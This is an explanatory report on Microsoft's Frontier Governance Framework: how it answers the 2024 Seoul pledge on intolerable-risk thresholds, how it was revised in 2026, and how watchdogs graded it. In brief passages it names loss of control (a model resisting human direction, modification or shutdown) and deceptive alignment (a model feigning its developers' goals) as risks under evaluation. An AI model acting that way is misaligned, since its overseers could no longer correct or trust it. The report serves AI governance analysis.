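# Microsoft's Seoul pledge to set intolerable-risk thresholds, and how outsiders judged it

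## What did Microsoft promise in Seoul?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary commitments that sixteen AI companies, including Microsoft, made at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. In Commitment II, the companies promised to set out the point at which a severe risk from one of their AI models would become intolerable. Microsoft responded with its Frontier Governance Framework (the Framework), which it published in February 2025 and revised in February 2026. Several outside groups have graded the Framework. Whether Microsoft published what it promised is a separate question from whether its thresholds are precise enough to bind it, because a company could publish everything it promised and still set thresholds too loose to stop it from doing anything.

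### The summit and the signatories

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The signatories' definition, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers general-purpose models and systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". An earlier official definition said "today's most advanced models", and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that without "today's" the frontier moves as models improve. In 2024 the frontier included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. The commitments therefore continue to apply as a company develops new generations of frontier models.

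The United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's opening-day press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the sixteen companies. Ten were North American: Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI and Cohere. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had joined them by 7 February 2025.

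Each company also agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit in the series, the AI Action Summit in Paris, which opened on 10 February 2025. The companies could change their approach later, as long as they explained the change publicly.

The pledges carry no legal weight (Redmond Channel Partner, *Microsoft Joins Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Other Tech Giants*, 2024). Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the UK press release but added that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The signatories named no body to check the frameworks against the text. The political setting had also shifted by the deadline. Wilhelm (2025), in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, observes that speakers in Paris talked more about the benefits of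 AI than its risks, which disappointed some civil society groups.

### The six parts of Commitment II

Commitments I to V concern the identification and management of risk, VI concerns accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII concern transparency towards outsiders. Commitment II is a single paragraph, but it contains six separate tasks for the company:

1. Set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".
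2. Assess whether a model or system has breached those thresholds, and monitor how close it is to a breach.
3. Define the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including the company's home government "as appropriate".
4. Align the thresholds with relevant international agreements to which the home government is a party.
5. Explain how the company decided on the thresholds.
6. Give "specific examples of situations where the models or systems would pose intolerable risk".

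The wording is firmer for parts 1 and 2, which follow the phrase "They will", than for parts 3 to 6, which use "should". A company that sets out no thresholds has therefore broken an undertaking, while one that leaves out the examples has failed to follow something closer to a recommendation.

Part 2 is based on a footnote to the word "thresholds", which ends: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This is the closest the signatories came to saying how precise a threshold must be. If two competent testers could look at the same results and reasonably disagree about whether a model had breached a threshold, the company has arguably not met this standard. The company makes the assessment itself, though under Commitment I it should also consider results from outside evaluators and governments, again "as appropriate".

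For Microsoft, the home government in part 3 is the United States government, because the signatories defined the term by where a company has its headquarters. They did not define "trusted actors". Under Commitment VIII, a company must explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments, "if at all". *New voluntary commitments*, a May 2024 post on the EA Forum, describes this as a promise "to explain whether something is happening rather than do the thing".

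Part 4 gave companies little guidance, since the signatories named no agreement and governments had not yet settled on thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27 nations and the European Union announced at the Seoul summit that they intended to define such thresholds before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes a more modest ambition to develop proposals for discussion. In February 2025, Raman and colleagues still found no common definition, scale or policy for deciding which AI risks are intolerable. It would therefore have been hard to show that a company's thresholds conflicted with an international standard.

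### The promise not to develop or deploy

Commitment II matters mostly because of what the companies attached to it in Commitments III and IV. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such arrangements "if-then commitments", in which the company must respond in a set way if a model reaches a predefined threshold.

Each company sets its thresholds and assesses its model against them. If the model's risks meet or exceed a threshold, the company applies mitigations, meaning safeguards that lower the risk. The signatories mention changing how the system behaves and strongly securing unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft. The company may develop and deploy the model further only if it finds that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after mitigation, would stay below the threshold. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model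 or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

Without a defined threshold, nothing would trigger that last promise. A company that promised only never to release a model posing intolerable risk would never have to stop, because it could decide on the day of each release that the risk was tolerable. This is why Commitment IV refers to "pre-defined thresholds". Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that setting limits beforehand helps prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, at a point when a company may have a finished product and a launch date.

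Even if a threshold is well defined, a company that reaches it may continue the project if its safeguards are good enough, and the company itself decides whether they are. Beth Barnes, the founder of the model-testing non-profit METR, called the thresholds "red lines" in the UK press release, but she too described them as the point where development becomes unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation".

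According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out finding, with further testing, that a model was over a capability threshold.

### Capability thresholds and risk tolerances

A company can define its limit as a capability threshold or as a risk tolerance. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as enabling an amateur to carry out a cyberattack that disrupts critical national infrastructure. (Google had published a threshold much like this one by May 2024.) A risk tolerance states how much harm, at what probability, the company will accept. For example, releasing the model must not raise the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack in a given year by more than one percentage point. These figures are invented, but Koessler and colleagues use the same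 form to explain the idea. They call it a "risk threshold" and treat "risk tolerance" as a synonym.

Raman and colleagues describe capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. A model might cross the capability threshold but stay within the tolerance because only a few vetted customers can use it or because its safeguards block most misuse. If a model below the capability threshold gives a little help to a very large number of criminals, it might still exceed the tolerance.

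Regulators of older industries often state tolerances as numbers. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and below one in a million it is "broadly acceptable".

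It is disputed whether AI companies can do the same. An explicit risk tolerance ties decisions to harm, which is what people care about, and shows outsiders what trade-off the company has made. But nobody has decades of accident data for frontier models, and Koessler and colleagues judge current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. They also warn that a numerical limit may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Raman and colleagues add that, for rare or novel catastrophes, the estimates may span a very broad plausible range and provide no clear line. Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which a company defines a risk tolerance, uses it to help set its capability thresholds, and then relies mainly on those thresholds for day-to-day decisions. On this view, capability thresholds are a practical stand-in for a risk tolerance, and readers can judge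 them only if the company discloses that tolerance.

The signatories did not settle which of the two a company must give. The footnote to Commitment II allows companies to define thresholds using model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, deployment context or other relevant factors. The text does not require numbers. A company that describes dangerous capabilities only in words can therefore claim, with some justification, to have done part 1. A critic can reply that "intolerable" refers to risk, and that a list of capabilities does not tell readers how much risk the company would accept.

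*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) addresses this gap by scoring risk tolerance separately from capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework received only half marks for a verbal statement of its risk tolerance. OpenAI had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to that definition.

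### What Microsoft had in place before Seoul

Microsoft had made public statements about thresholds before it signed the Seoul pledge. In September 2023 the UK's Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies for their safety policies, and the companies published them on 27 October (UK government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). Microsoft announced its contribution the same day in *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023).

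In that statement Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI, the partner that supplied it with frontier models, had "together defined capability thresholds that act as a trigger to review models". The two companies reviewed models before their first release or later deployment through a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes they had established in 2021. GPT-4 was among the models reviewed. Microsoft also described its own later safety review, in which it tested a model inside the finished product. It supported a globally coordinated licensing regime for highly capable frontier models, which went further on regulation than the Seoul text later would.

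These thresholds did less than the ones in Commitment II. A model that crossed one got a review, but Microsoft mentioned no level of risk at which the review would have to reject the model. Microsoft also didn't describe the thresholds, so outsiders couldn't check whether a model had crossed them. *New voluntary commitments*, based on a quick survey of public information in May 2024, credited only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with thresholds of the kind the pledge called for. In August 2024, two members of the US Congress were still asking OpenAI what capability threshold brought a model before the Deployment Safety Board (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

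There is also some evidence that the board did not always control what Microsoft did. In a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but Microsoft later reversed that denial, according to Warren and Trahan. The tests predate the Seoul pledge and so cannot have breached it, but they began without the review that was supposed to come first.

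When Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, said in the UK government press release that the company's work on responsible AI dated back to 2016. He called the commitments "an important acknowledgement of how safety frameworks must help to address risks" at the frontier, and said that the industry must keep adapting its policies, practices and frameworks to science and to what society expects. He did not mention intolerable risk or the promise to halt. Microsoft had until the Paris summit, a little under nine months away, to state its own thresholds.

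## Where does Microsoft's framework draw the line?

In the Framework, Microsoft sorts its most capable models into four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical) and promises to release a model only once safeguards have reduced its risk to low or medium. Neither the 2025 text nor the 2026 revision contains the word "intolerable", so readers have to infer which level corresponds to the limit in Commitment II.

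### Which models get a rating

In Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), the company lists three tracked capabilities, meaning dangerous abilities that it watches for:

- **CBRN weapons:** giving significant uplift to someone who wants to develop and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Uplift is the extra help a model gives beyond what other available tools and information give.
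- **Offensive cyberoperations:** giving significant uplift to someone who wants to carry out highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Advanced autonomy:** completing expert-level tasks without human help, including AI research and development.

Microsoft chose these capabilities, with advice from internal and external experts, because they could emerge in the short to medium term and threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. It left more speculative dangers to research. A separate, company-wide responsible AI programme covers harms that depend mainly on how and where customers use a model.

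Microsoft also builds many models for speed and efficiency rather than advanced abilities, and it does not put all of them through the full process. It uses a first screening, the leading indicator assessment, to identify which ones need closer testing. The screening uses general benchmarks in six areas: general reasoning, science and mathematics, long documents, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and software engineering. Microsoft assumes that a model with unusual general ability may also have dangerous abilities. It only uses benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, since easier ones would leave little room to detect improvement.

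Under the 2025 version, Microsoft screens a model if it judges that the model may have frontier capabilities or that a team is trying to give it some. It also screens any model that uses more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual calculations) in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training. Microsoft called the link between computing power and performance imperfect and promised to revisit the figure. It runs the screening during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment, and then at least every six months.

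A model moves on to the deeper capability assessment if it shows "frontier capabilities". Microsoft defined these as a significant jump past the existing frontier in one of the six areas, or better-than-frontier performance in most of them. Because this test is relative, a model that only matched its best competitors would not need the deeper assessment, even if those competitors could already help someone build a weapon.

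In the deeper assessment, Microsoft's testers test directly for the tracked capabilities. They also try to draw out the most the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular task) or connecting it to tools, using about the resources a realistic attacker would have. They then consider factors outside the model, such as safeguards in the surrounding product and how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The result is a rating on each tracked capability, before any safeguards.

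### The four levels

The high and critical levels, in paraphrase, are:

| Tracked capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Meaningfully helps a PhD-level expert develop and deliver a new threat, or a person with a general science education develop and deliver a known one | Meaningfully helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known one |
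| Offensive cyberoperations | Meaningfully helps an attacker of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Meaningfully helps a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or enables a well-funded expert to attack hardened targets in new and effective ways |
| Advanced autonomy | Completes a range of general tasks worth several days of human work and recovers from complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost, greatly speeding it up |

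All of these thresholds are verbal. Microsoft argued that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young. The cost is that neighbouring levels can overlap. A model that helped a low-skilled attacker find previously unknown software flaws and use them against a power grid would fit both the high and the critical description. (The phrase "meaningful uplift", on which four of the six cells depend, has drawn criticism of its own.)

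Microsoft can release models rated low or medium risk under the ordinary rules of its responsible AI programme. High and critical models share one deployment requirement, "further review and mitigations", so a critical rating does not itself forbid release. The two levels differ in the security they require. For a high-risk model, Microsoft promises to protect the weights against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, using encryption, restricted access and simulated attacks. A critical model gets the highest level of protection. Microsoft admits that security practices for such models need more work, and says only that they will "likely include" measures such as tamper-resistant workstations and limits on how fast data can leave the network.

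### Safeguards, a second rating and the decision to release

Microsoft's safety mitigations include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for abuse, and releasing the model first to a small group of trusted users. After applying them, staff rate the model again. If the rating is still high or critical, they look for further safeguards. If Microsoft identifies "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate", it promises to pause development and deployment until mitigation practices can address the risk.

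In practice, Microsoft therefore draws the line between medium and high risk, and applies it after mitigation. This is the Framework's closest equivalent to a threshold of intolerable risk. The Framework describes critical risk as more severe than high, but Microsoft sets no additional bar on release at that level.

The final decision rests with the executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance, or with people they delegate it to. According to Microsoft, staff must give them a recommendation that makes a three-part case:

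1. Mitigation has brought the model down to low or medium risk.
2. The model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk.
3. The mitigations and documentation will allow a secure and trustworthy deployment.

The executives must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to find out what the model can do at its best. Microsoft promised to publish the model's risk classification and information about its capabilities, limitations and evaluations, except for details that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive.

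### One model, from screening to release or pause

Whether a model is screened can depend on judgement. Suppose Microsoft trains a coding model under the 2025 rules with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the amount that automatically triggers screening. The model would be screened only if someone decided that its developers were aiming for frontier capabilities or that it might have them.

The model beats the best existing model by eight percentage points on software engineering and is roughly level with it in the other five areas. One "significant jump" is enough to require a deeper assessment, but Microsoft did not say how many points count as one. If staff decide that eight is too few, the model never gets a rating.

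Suppose the testers decide it is enough to warrant a deeper assessment. In that assessment, the model finishes most projects that would take a person two or three days, but it sometimes gets stuck when its working environment changes. The medium level covers tasks that take a few hours, with a person stepping in after complex errors. The high level starts at tasks that take several days, with the model correcting such errors itself. The testers have to decide how often the model must succeed and how hard to push it to be satisfied they have seen its best performance. They may also consider how much it adds to what existing models can do before they rate it high.

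Microsoft must now secure the model's weights more tightly and find safeguards that lower its rating. For a weapons capability, refusal training is an obvious choice. It works less well for autonomy, because a coding model that refuses long projects is little use to customers. Monitoring the model or restricting access doesn't change what it can do.

Microsoft described the purpose of the second rating in one sentence as keeping the model's "risk level" at low or medium, and in another as making sure that "capabilities are rated low or medium". On the first reading, close monitoring and a short list of trusted customers might be enough for a medium rating. On the second, the model would still be rated high with those safeguards, and Microsoft could release it only after making it less capable. Someone has to choose between these readings, and the choice could determine whether Microsoft can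 release the model as it is.

If staff settle on a medium rating, the executives weigh the benefits against the remaining risk, but Microsoft set out no method for doing so. If the rating stays high, staff try more safeguards, with no stated limit on the number of attempts. The promised pause begins only when Microsoft concludes that it cannot sufficiently mitigate the risk. Until then, it may keep developing the model without releasing it.

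### What changed in February 2026

The February 2026 edition of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the thresholds for the three original capabilities word for word and leaves the pause clause and the three-part case unchanged. It appears to be the current version, since Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), which covers events up to August 2026, still links to it.

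Microsoft added two tracked capabilities. Loss of control is a model's ability to undermine human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Harmful manipulation is the ability to distort people's behaviour or beliefs strategically and at scale. Microsoft set no risk levels for either, writing that it was still researching how to evaluate models before deployment and how to set "appropriate risk acceptance criteria". Testers therefore cannot rate a model as high on loss of control, although Microsoft's general promise to pause over a risk it cannot mitigate would still apply.

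The rules on which models to screen changed more. Microsoft dropped both the 10^26 trigger and the one based on a model's expected capabilities. It now screens any model covered by the frontier-model requirements of applicable laws, naming the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. It also screens its own and other companies' models after substantial fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the base model. If Microsoft does not know how much computing power another company used, it sets the limit at a third of 10^25 operations.

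This widens the scope in one respect, because the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old figure. But Microsoft no longer promises to screen a model just because its staff expect it to be unusually capable, so a very efficient model could be strong and still fall below the legal limits. The revision also omits the old definition of "frontier capabilities", though a model must still show them to qualify for a deeper assessment.

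Under the 2025 version, Microsoft had to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months. Now it does so when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for example if customers become able to fine-tune it. Microsoft still screens models every six months, and now also screens them after post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. It reviews the Framework itself at least every twelve months, instead of every six.

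Elsewhere, Microsoft was more specific than before. It now describes how staff and external experts model risk. For each tracked capability, they work out particular scenarios, who might carry them out, which technical obstacles stand in the way, and how likely and severe the results would be. Staff use those obstacles to help rule out some scenarios at the screening stage, and use the most important scenarios to guide the deeper tests. Experts independent of the development team decide when to bring in outside evaluators. Microsoft also promises to publish any material revision of the Framework within 30 days of adopting it.

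In the Transparency Report, Microsoft said that the 2026 changes did not reflect "shifts in operational policy" and offered greater transparency about existing practice. That may be true of the risk modelling and the use of outside evaluators, but it is harder to reconcile with the Framework's change log, which lists a new scope and a new schedule for deeper assessments. Even if Microsoft's teams already worked this way, its public commitments have changed.

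### What the laws add

The 2025 Framework was voluntary, like the Seoul pledge. By February 2026, Microsoft was revising it partly to meet legal requirements. The change log cites the California and New York acts and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

California's act matters most for whether the Framework binds Microsoft. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

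The penalty's usefulness depends on the wording of the framework it enforces. A breach would be fairly easy to show if Microsoft released a high-rated model without a second rating, or without sending the executives a recommendation. It would be much harder to prove that eight percentage points was a "significant jump", or that the executives were wrong to think the benefits outweighed the risk. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise promise is easier to break.

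The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Microsoft's best-documented recent model falls well short of that. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model that uses about 35 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 7 × 10^24 operations, not counting later reinforcement learning. This is less than a tenth of California's threshold. It is also below the EU's, unless reinforcement learning added more than about 40%.

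Microsoft's next base model, MAI-Base-2, may cross the EU's computing threshold. *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed a Business Insider report on the model, which uses 80 billion parameters at a time. If Microsoft trained it on as much text as MAI-Thinking-1, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, still far below California's threshold. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, told staff that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power to train. Efficiency gains like this weaken any rule that uses computing power to decide which models need testing.

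### Has Microsoft published any ratings?

Microsoft's documents on MAI-Thinking-1 do not place it at any of the four levels. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* does not mention the Framework and refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations. The technical report describes tests of whether users could get the model to break its safety rules, including more than 2,170 adversarial scenarios over fifteen rounds of internal testing. But it puts "structured dangerous-capability / uplift evaluations", the kind of tests that a rating on CBRN weapons would need, outside the scope of the release. The Transparency Report discusses harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse in relation to the model, but gives no risk level.

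Microsoft may have followed the Framework despite the missing rating. By the estimate above, MAI-Thinking-1 may have been too small for the 2026 rules to require even a screening. It might not have received a rating under the 2025 rules either, since Microsoft AI says the model "does not lead the field". But Microsoft has not publicly given either reason, so outsiders can't tell whether it screened the model and found nothing unusual or never screened it.

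MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small model that Microsoft released in July 2026 to find and fix software vulnerabilities, is a more awkward case. Microsoft AI's model card, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026), reports that the company's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) tested "leading indicators of cyber capability", including the ability to generate malware and develop complete exploits. An independent assessor found no critical-severity problems, and the model scored zero on ExploitGym, a benchmark for generating exploits. Microsoft also limited access to approved customers of its vulnerability-scanning system.

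These tests resemble what the Framework asks for, but Microsoft AI neither names the Framework nor gives the model a level. ("Critical-severity" describes the assessor's individual findings, not the Framework's critical level.) The model uses only 5 billion parameters at a time, so a screening based on computing power would probably miss it, even though it specialises in one of the tracked capabilities. Microsoft is also producing such models quickly, and announced seven more in November 2026, including MAI Cyber 2 Flash, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026).

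The Framework mostly excludes the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Microsoft sells. In the 2025 version, Microsoft referred to its "most advanced AI models" without saying whether that included partners' models. In 2026 Microsoft wrote that the Framework "governs first party frontier model development", meaning models it develops itself. Another company's model is covered only if Microsoft fine-tunes it heavily, so Microsoft doesn't have to rate a model that it only offers to customers. Microsoft (2023) had already said that, for frontier models, its deployment work built on OpenAI's development practices. A customer who uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's thresholds for these risks.

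## Does the framework contain what the pledge asked for?

Microsoft set thresholds and described how it would test models against them, which were the two parts of Commitment II that the signatories worded as firm promises. It did much less on the four parts worded with "should". It said little about how it arrived at the thresholds, credited no government with input, cited no international agreement and gave few examples.

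### Parts 1 and 2: thresholds and tests

In the first part of the pledge, Microsoft agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. An appendix to the 2025 Framework describes four risk levels for each of the three original capabilities. Microsoft calls none of them intolerable, but it promises to release a model only if the rating after mitigation is low or medium, so a high rating is the limit in practice. These levels are enough to count as thresholds, but they don't cover loss of control and harmful manipulation, which Microsoft added in 2026 without any levels.

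The second part has two halves. The first is to check whether a model has breached a threshold, and the deeper capability assessment covers this. Microsoft promises to record each test's method and result, and any doubts about whether the test is valid.

The framework is weaker on the second half, monitoring how close a model is to breaching a threshold. Microsoft's regular screening compares a model's general ability with that of other models, which only roughly indicates how close the model is to being able to help someone build a chemical weapon. Microsoft acknowledged this in 2025, writing that it meant to screen for the dangerous capabilities more directly as tests improved. One heading in the framework mentions a "safety buffer", which suggests a margin between what a model can do and the threshold, but the text under it doesn't specify one.

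In its guidance on documentation for customers, Microsoft suggests that the documentation "could" list tasks that a model reliably fails and would have to complete to be rated high or critical. Such a list would show outsiders how far the model was from those ratings, but Microsoft did not promise to provide one.

### Parts 3 and 4: outside input and international agreements

Companies were supposed to define their thresholds with input from trusted actors. Microsoft credits "the advice of both internal and external experts", whom it doesn't name, in a sentence about its list of tracked capabilities. It credits nobody with advice on the thresholds. An expert could agree that cyberattacks belong on the list and still think Microsoft tolerates too much help with them. A generous reader might count the advice as partial input on the thresholds, since choosing a capability is the first step in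 defining a threshold for it.

The Framework describes governments as supporters of the Seoul pledge and partners in future research. Microsoft does not mention any advice from the US government on where to set its risk thresholds. The signatories asked for government input only "as appropriate", so Microsoft could argue that it wasn't appropriate here, but it doesn't do so in the Framework.

Microsoft has since begun working with governments on testing. It reports in an online summary of its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* that it "established partnerships with government institutes to advance evaluation". On 12 June 2026, Microsoft and Singapore signed a memorandum agreeing to collaborate on testing frontier models and to exchange best practices and governance frameworks (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI models*).

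As described, the partnerships cover testing rather than thresholds. A government laboratory could establish that a model helps beginners write malware without deciding how much help is too much. Its results would be more relevant to Commitment I, under which companies should consider evaluations by governments. The exchange of governance frameworks with Singapore might eventually address thresholds, but Singapore is not Microsoft's home government. Any agreement signed in 2026 came too late to shape the thresholds Microsoft published in February 2025.

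The 2025 Framework does not address part 4, on international agreements. Microsoft cites several technical standards, including security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, but these concern protecting models from attack. It had few agreements on AI to choose from. Microsoft wrote that better methods of risk assessment would be needed "if countries are to meaningfully calibrate risk thresholds".

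The framework could have discussed two older treaties that bear on its threshold for CBRN weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States is a party to both. They bind governments rather than companies, so Microsoft's thresholds do not formally conflict with them. But Microsoft's medium level includes models that give a PhD-level expert "some assistance" in developing a known threat, and Microsoft allows the release of such models under its ordinary rules. An explanation of how Microsoft reconciles this with treaties that ban the weapons outright would have been useful.

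### Parts 5 and 6: reasons and examples

Microsoft says it describes its thresholds in words because this is more flexible while the science is young. Most other companies made the same choice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, names only xAI and Magic as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

But part 5 calls for an explanation of how a company decided on its thresholds, and Microsoft's reason doesn't explain why it set any of the levels where it did. For advanced autonomy, the reason doesn't justify the step from "a few hours" of human work at the medium level to "multiple days" at the high level. These descriptions also leave a gap, since a model able to do one full day's work fits neither.

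Other companies explained more about how they chose their thresholds. In the passages that METR quotes, Google DeepMind describes tracing the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then setting each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. Meta started from scenarios that could end in catastrophe and asked whether its model would uniquely enable someone to carry one out. Outsiders may disagree with the resulting thresholds, but they can see what the companies based them on. Microsoft's 2026 account of its risk modelling describes a similar method, but its thresholds stayed the same, so it is unclear whether the modelling influenced them.

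Part 6 calls for specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. Only one of Microsoft's descriptions of high or critical risk levels contains anything labelled as an example. At the high level for cyberoperations, Microsoft mentions a model that helps an attacker by finding chains of previously unknown software flaws or developing complex malware. The other descriptions are general. Those for weapons and cyberattacks specify the kind of person helped and the kind of help, such as "meaningful uplift" to someone with a general science education. Those for advanced autonomy describe work that a model could do by itself.

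Those descriptions count as examples of dangerous situations only on a lenient view. According to the text in AGORA, the pledge's thresholds "should also be accompanied by" examples, which implies that the examples are in addition to the thresholds. Meta came closer to what the signatories asked for. In one of its scenarios, small groups of people with low or moderate skill consistently carry out complex biology laboratory procedures. OpenAI explained what it meant by a "highly dangerous" new biological threat by comparing it to the agents in the most serious category used by the US Centers for Disease Control.

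### The Seoul Tracker

The best-known check on the Seoul pledge is the Seoul Commitment Tracker, an online report card from the Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit founded in early 2024. It assesses the sixteen original signatories' progress on what the Midas Project calls "the five key components" of the pledge and gives each company a letter grade. Tyler Johnston, the group's executive director, described the grades as one opinionated view of how good the commitments were on paper and, where there was evidence, in practice. He advised readers not to take them too seriously.

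In a press release of 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen companies had not fully met the commitments. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The group described risk thresholds as vague and non-comprehensive across all the companies, "including OpenAI and Microsoft". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, says that the Midas Project's tracker found six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short.

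The release does not give Microsoft's grade, which remains unconfirmed, but the published numbers narrow the range. According to METR's list, ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Microsoft, had published a safety policy by December 2025. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai had not. If the other ten had all published by the deadline, these six probably received the six F grades, which would put Microsoft's grade between an F and a B-.

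It is less clear whether the Midas Project counted Microsoft as having fulfilled the pledge. The release names Meta and xAI among the companies that did not fulfill it. If they were two of the four that partly complied, Microsoft was one of the eight remaining companies, six of which had fully met the pledge. Microsoft therefore probably received full marks for completeness. Johnston planned to update the tracker as companies revised their policies, so Microsoft's standing may have changed since.

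A company could fulfil every component and still get a poor grade, because fulfilment depends on whether it published each thing it had promised, while the grade also reflects how good those things are. Six companies fulfilled every component, and none of them got higher than a B-. Microsoft, for example, gave a reason for using words rather than numbers in its thresholds. That could count as the promised explanation, but a reviewer judging quality would notice that it doesn't explain where any of the thresholds lie.

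The Midas Project did not say in the release what was missing from Microsoft's thresholds in particular. "Non-comprehensive" fits Microsoft's framework, which then tracked only three capabilities. The group praised many companies for addressing dangers such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, and named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as examples. Microsoft's two additions in 2026 partly filled this gap, but they had no risk levels, so they did not make the thresholds less vague.

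### Do escape clauses break the pledge?

As the deadline passed, Johnston asked whether a policy with a broad enough disclaimer fulfils a commitment. He was writing about Meta and Google, not Microsoft. Meta had promised to protect its models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Google had written that its adoption of its own safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Johnston pointed out that the Seoul pledge contains no exception for commercial interest or rivals' behaviour.

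Microsoft's 2025 Framework has neither of these disclaimers. Its promise to pause if Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk does not mention cost or competitors, which makes Microsoft's text firmer on this point than the other two.

However, competitors can affect Microsoft's ratings indirectly. Testers rating a model consider how much it adds to existing tools and information, including "currently available open-weights models", which anyone can download and run. Suppose a rival releases an open-weights model that can guide a science graduate through making a known chemical weapon. A new Microsoft model with the same ability would add little, and testers could reasonably rate it below high. There is a good argument for this approach, because withholding Microsoft's model would prevent little harm. But the amount of dangerous help Microsoft will tolerate can rise as other companies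 release more capable models, without any change to the Framework.

Microsoft also kept the right to loosen its rules. It wrote in 2025 that scientific advances might "remove the need for existing requirements", and that its Chief Responsible AI Officer would review any change before it took effect. The Seoul signatories had allowed this if companies explained the changes publicly.

### METR, AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index

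METR's comparison is the most favourable to Microsoft and the least demanding. METR looked for nine elements common in safety policies, such as capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. Microsoft's policy has all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and G42. Some others do not, including Amazon's and xAI's, which lack conditions for halting development.

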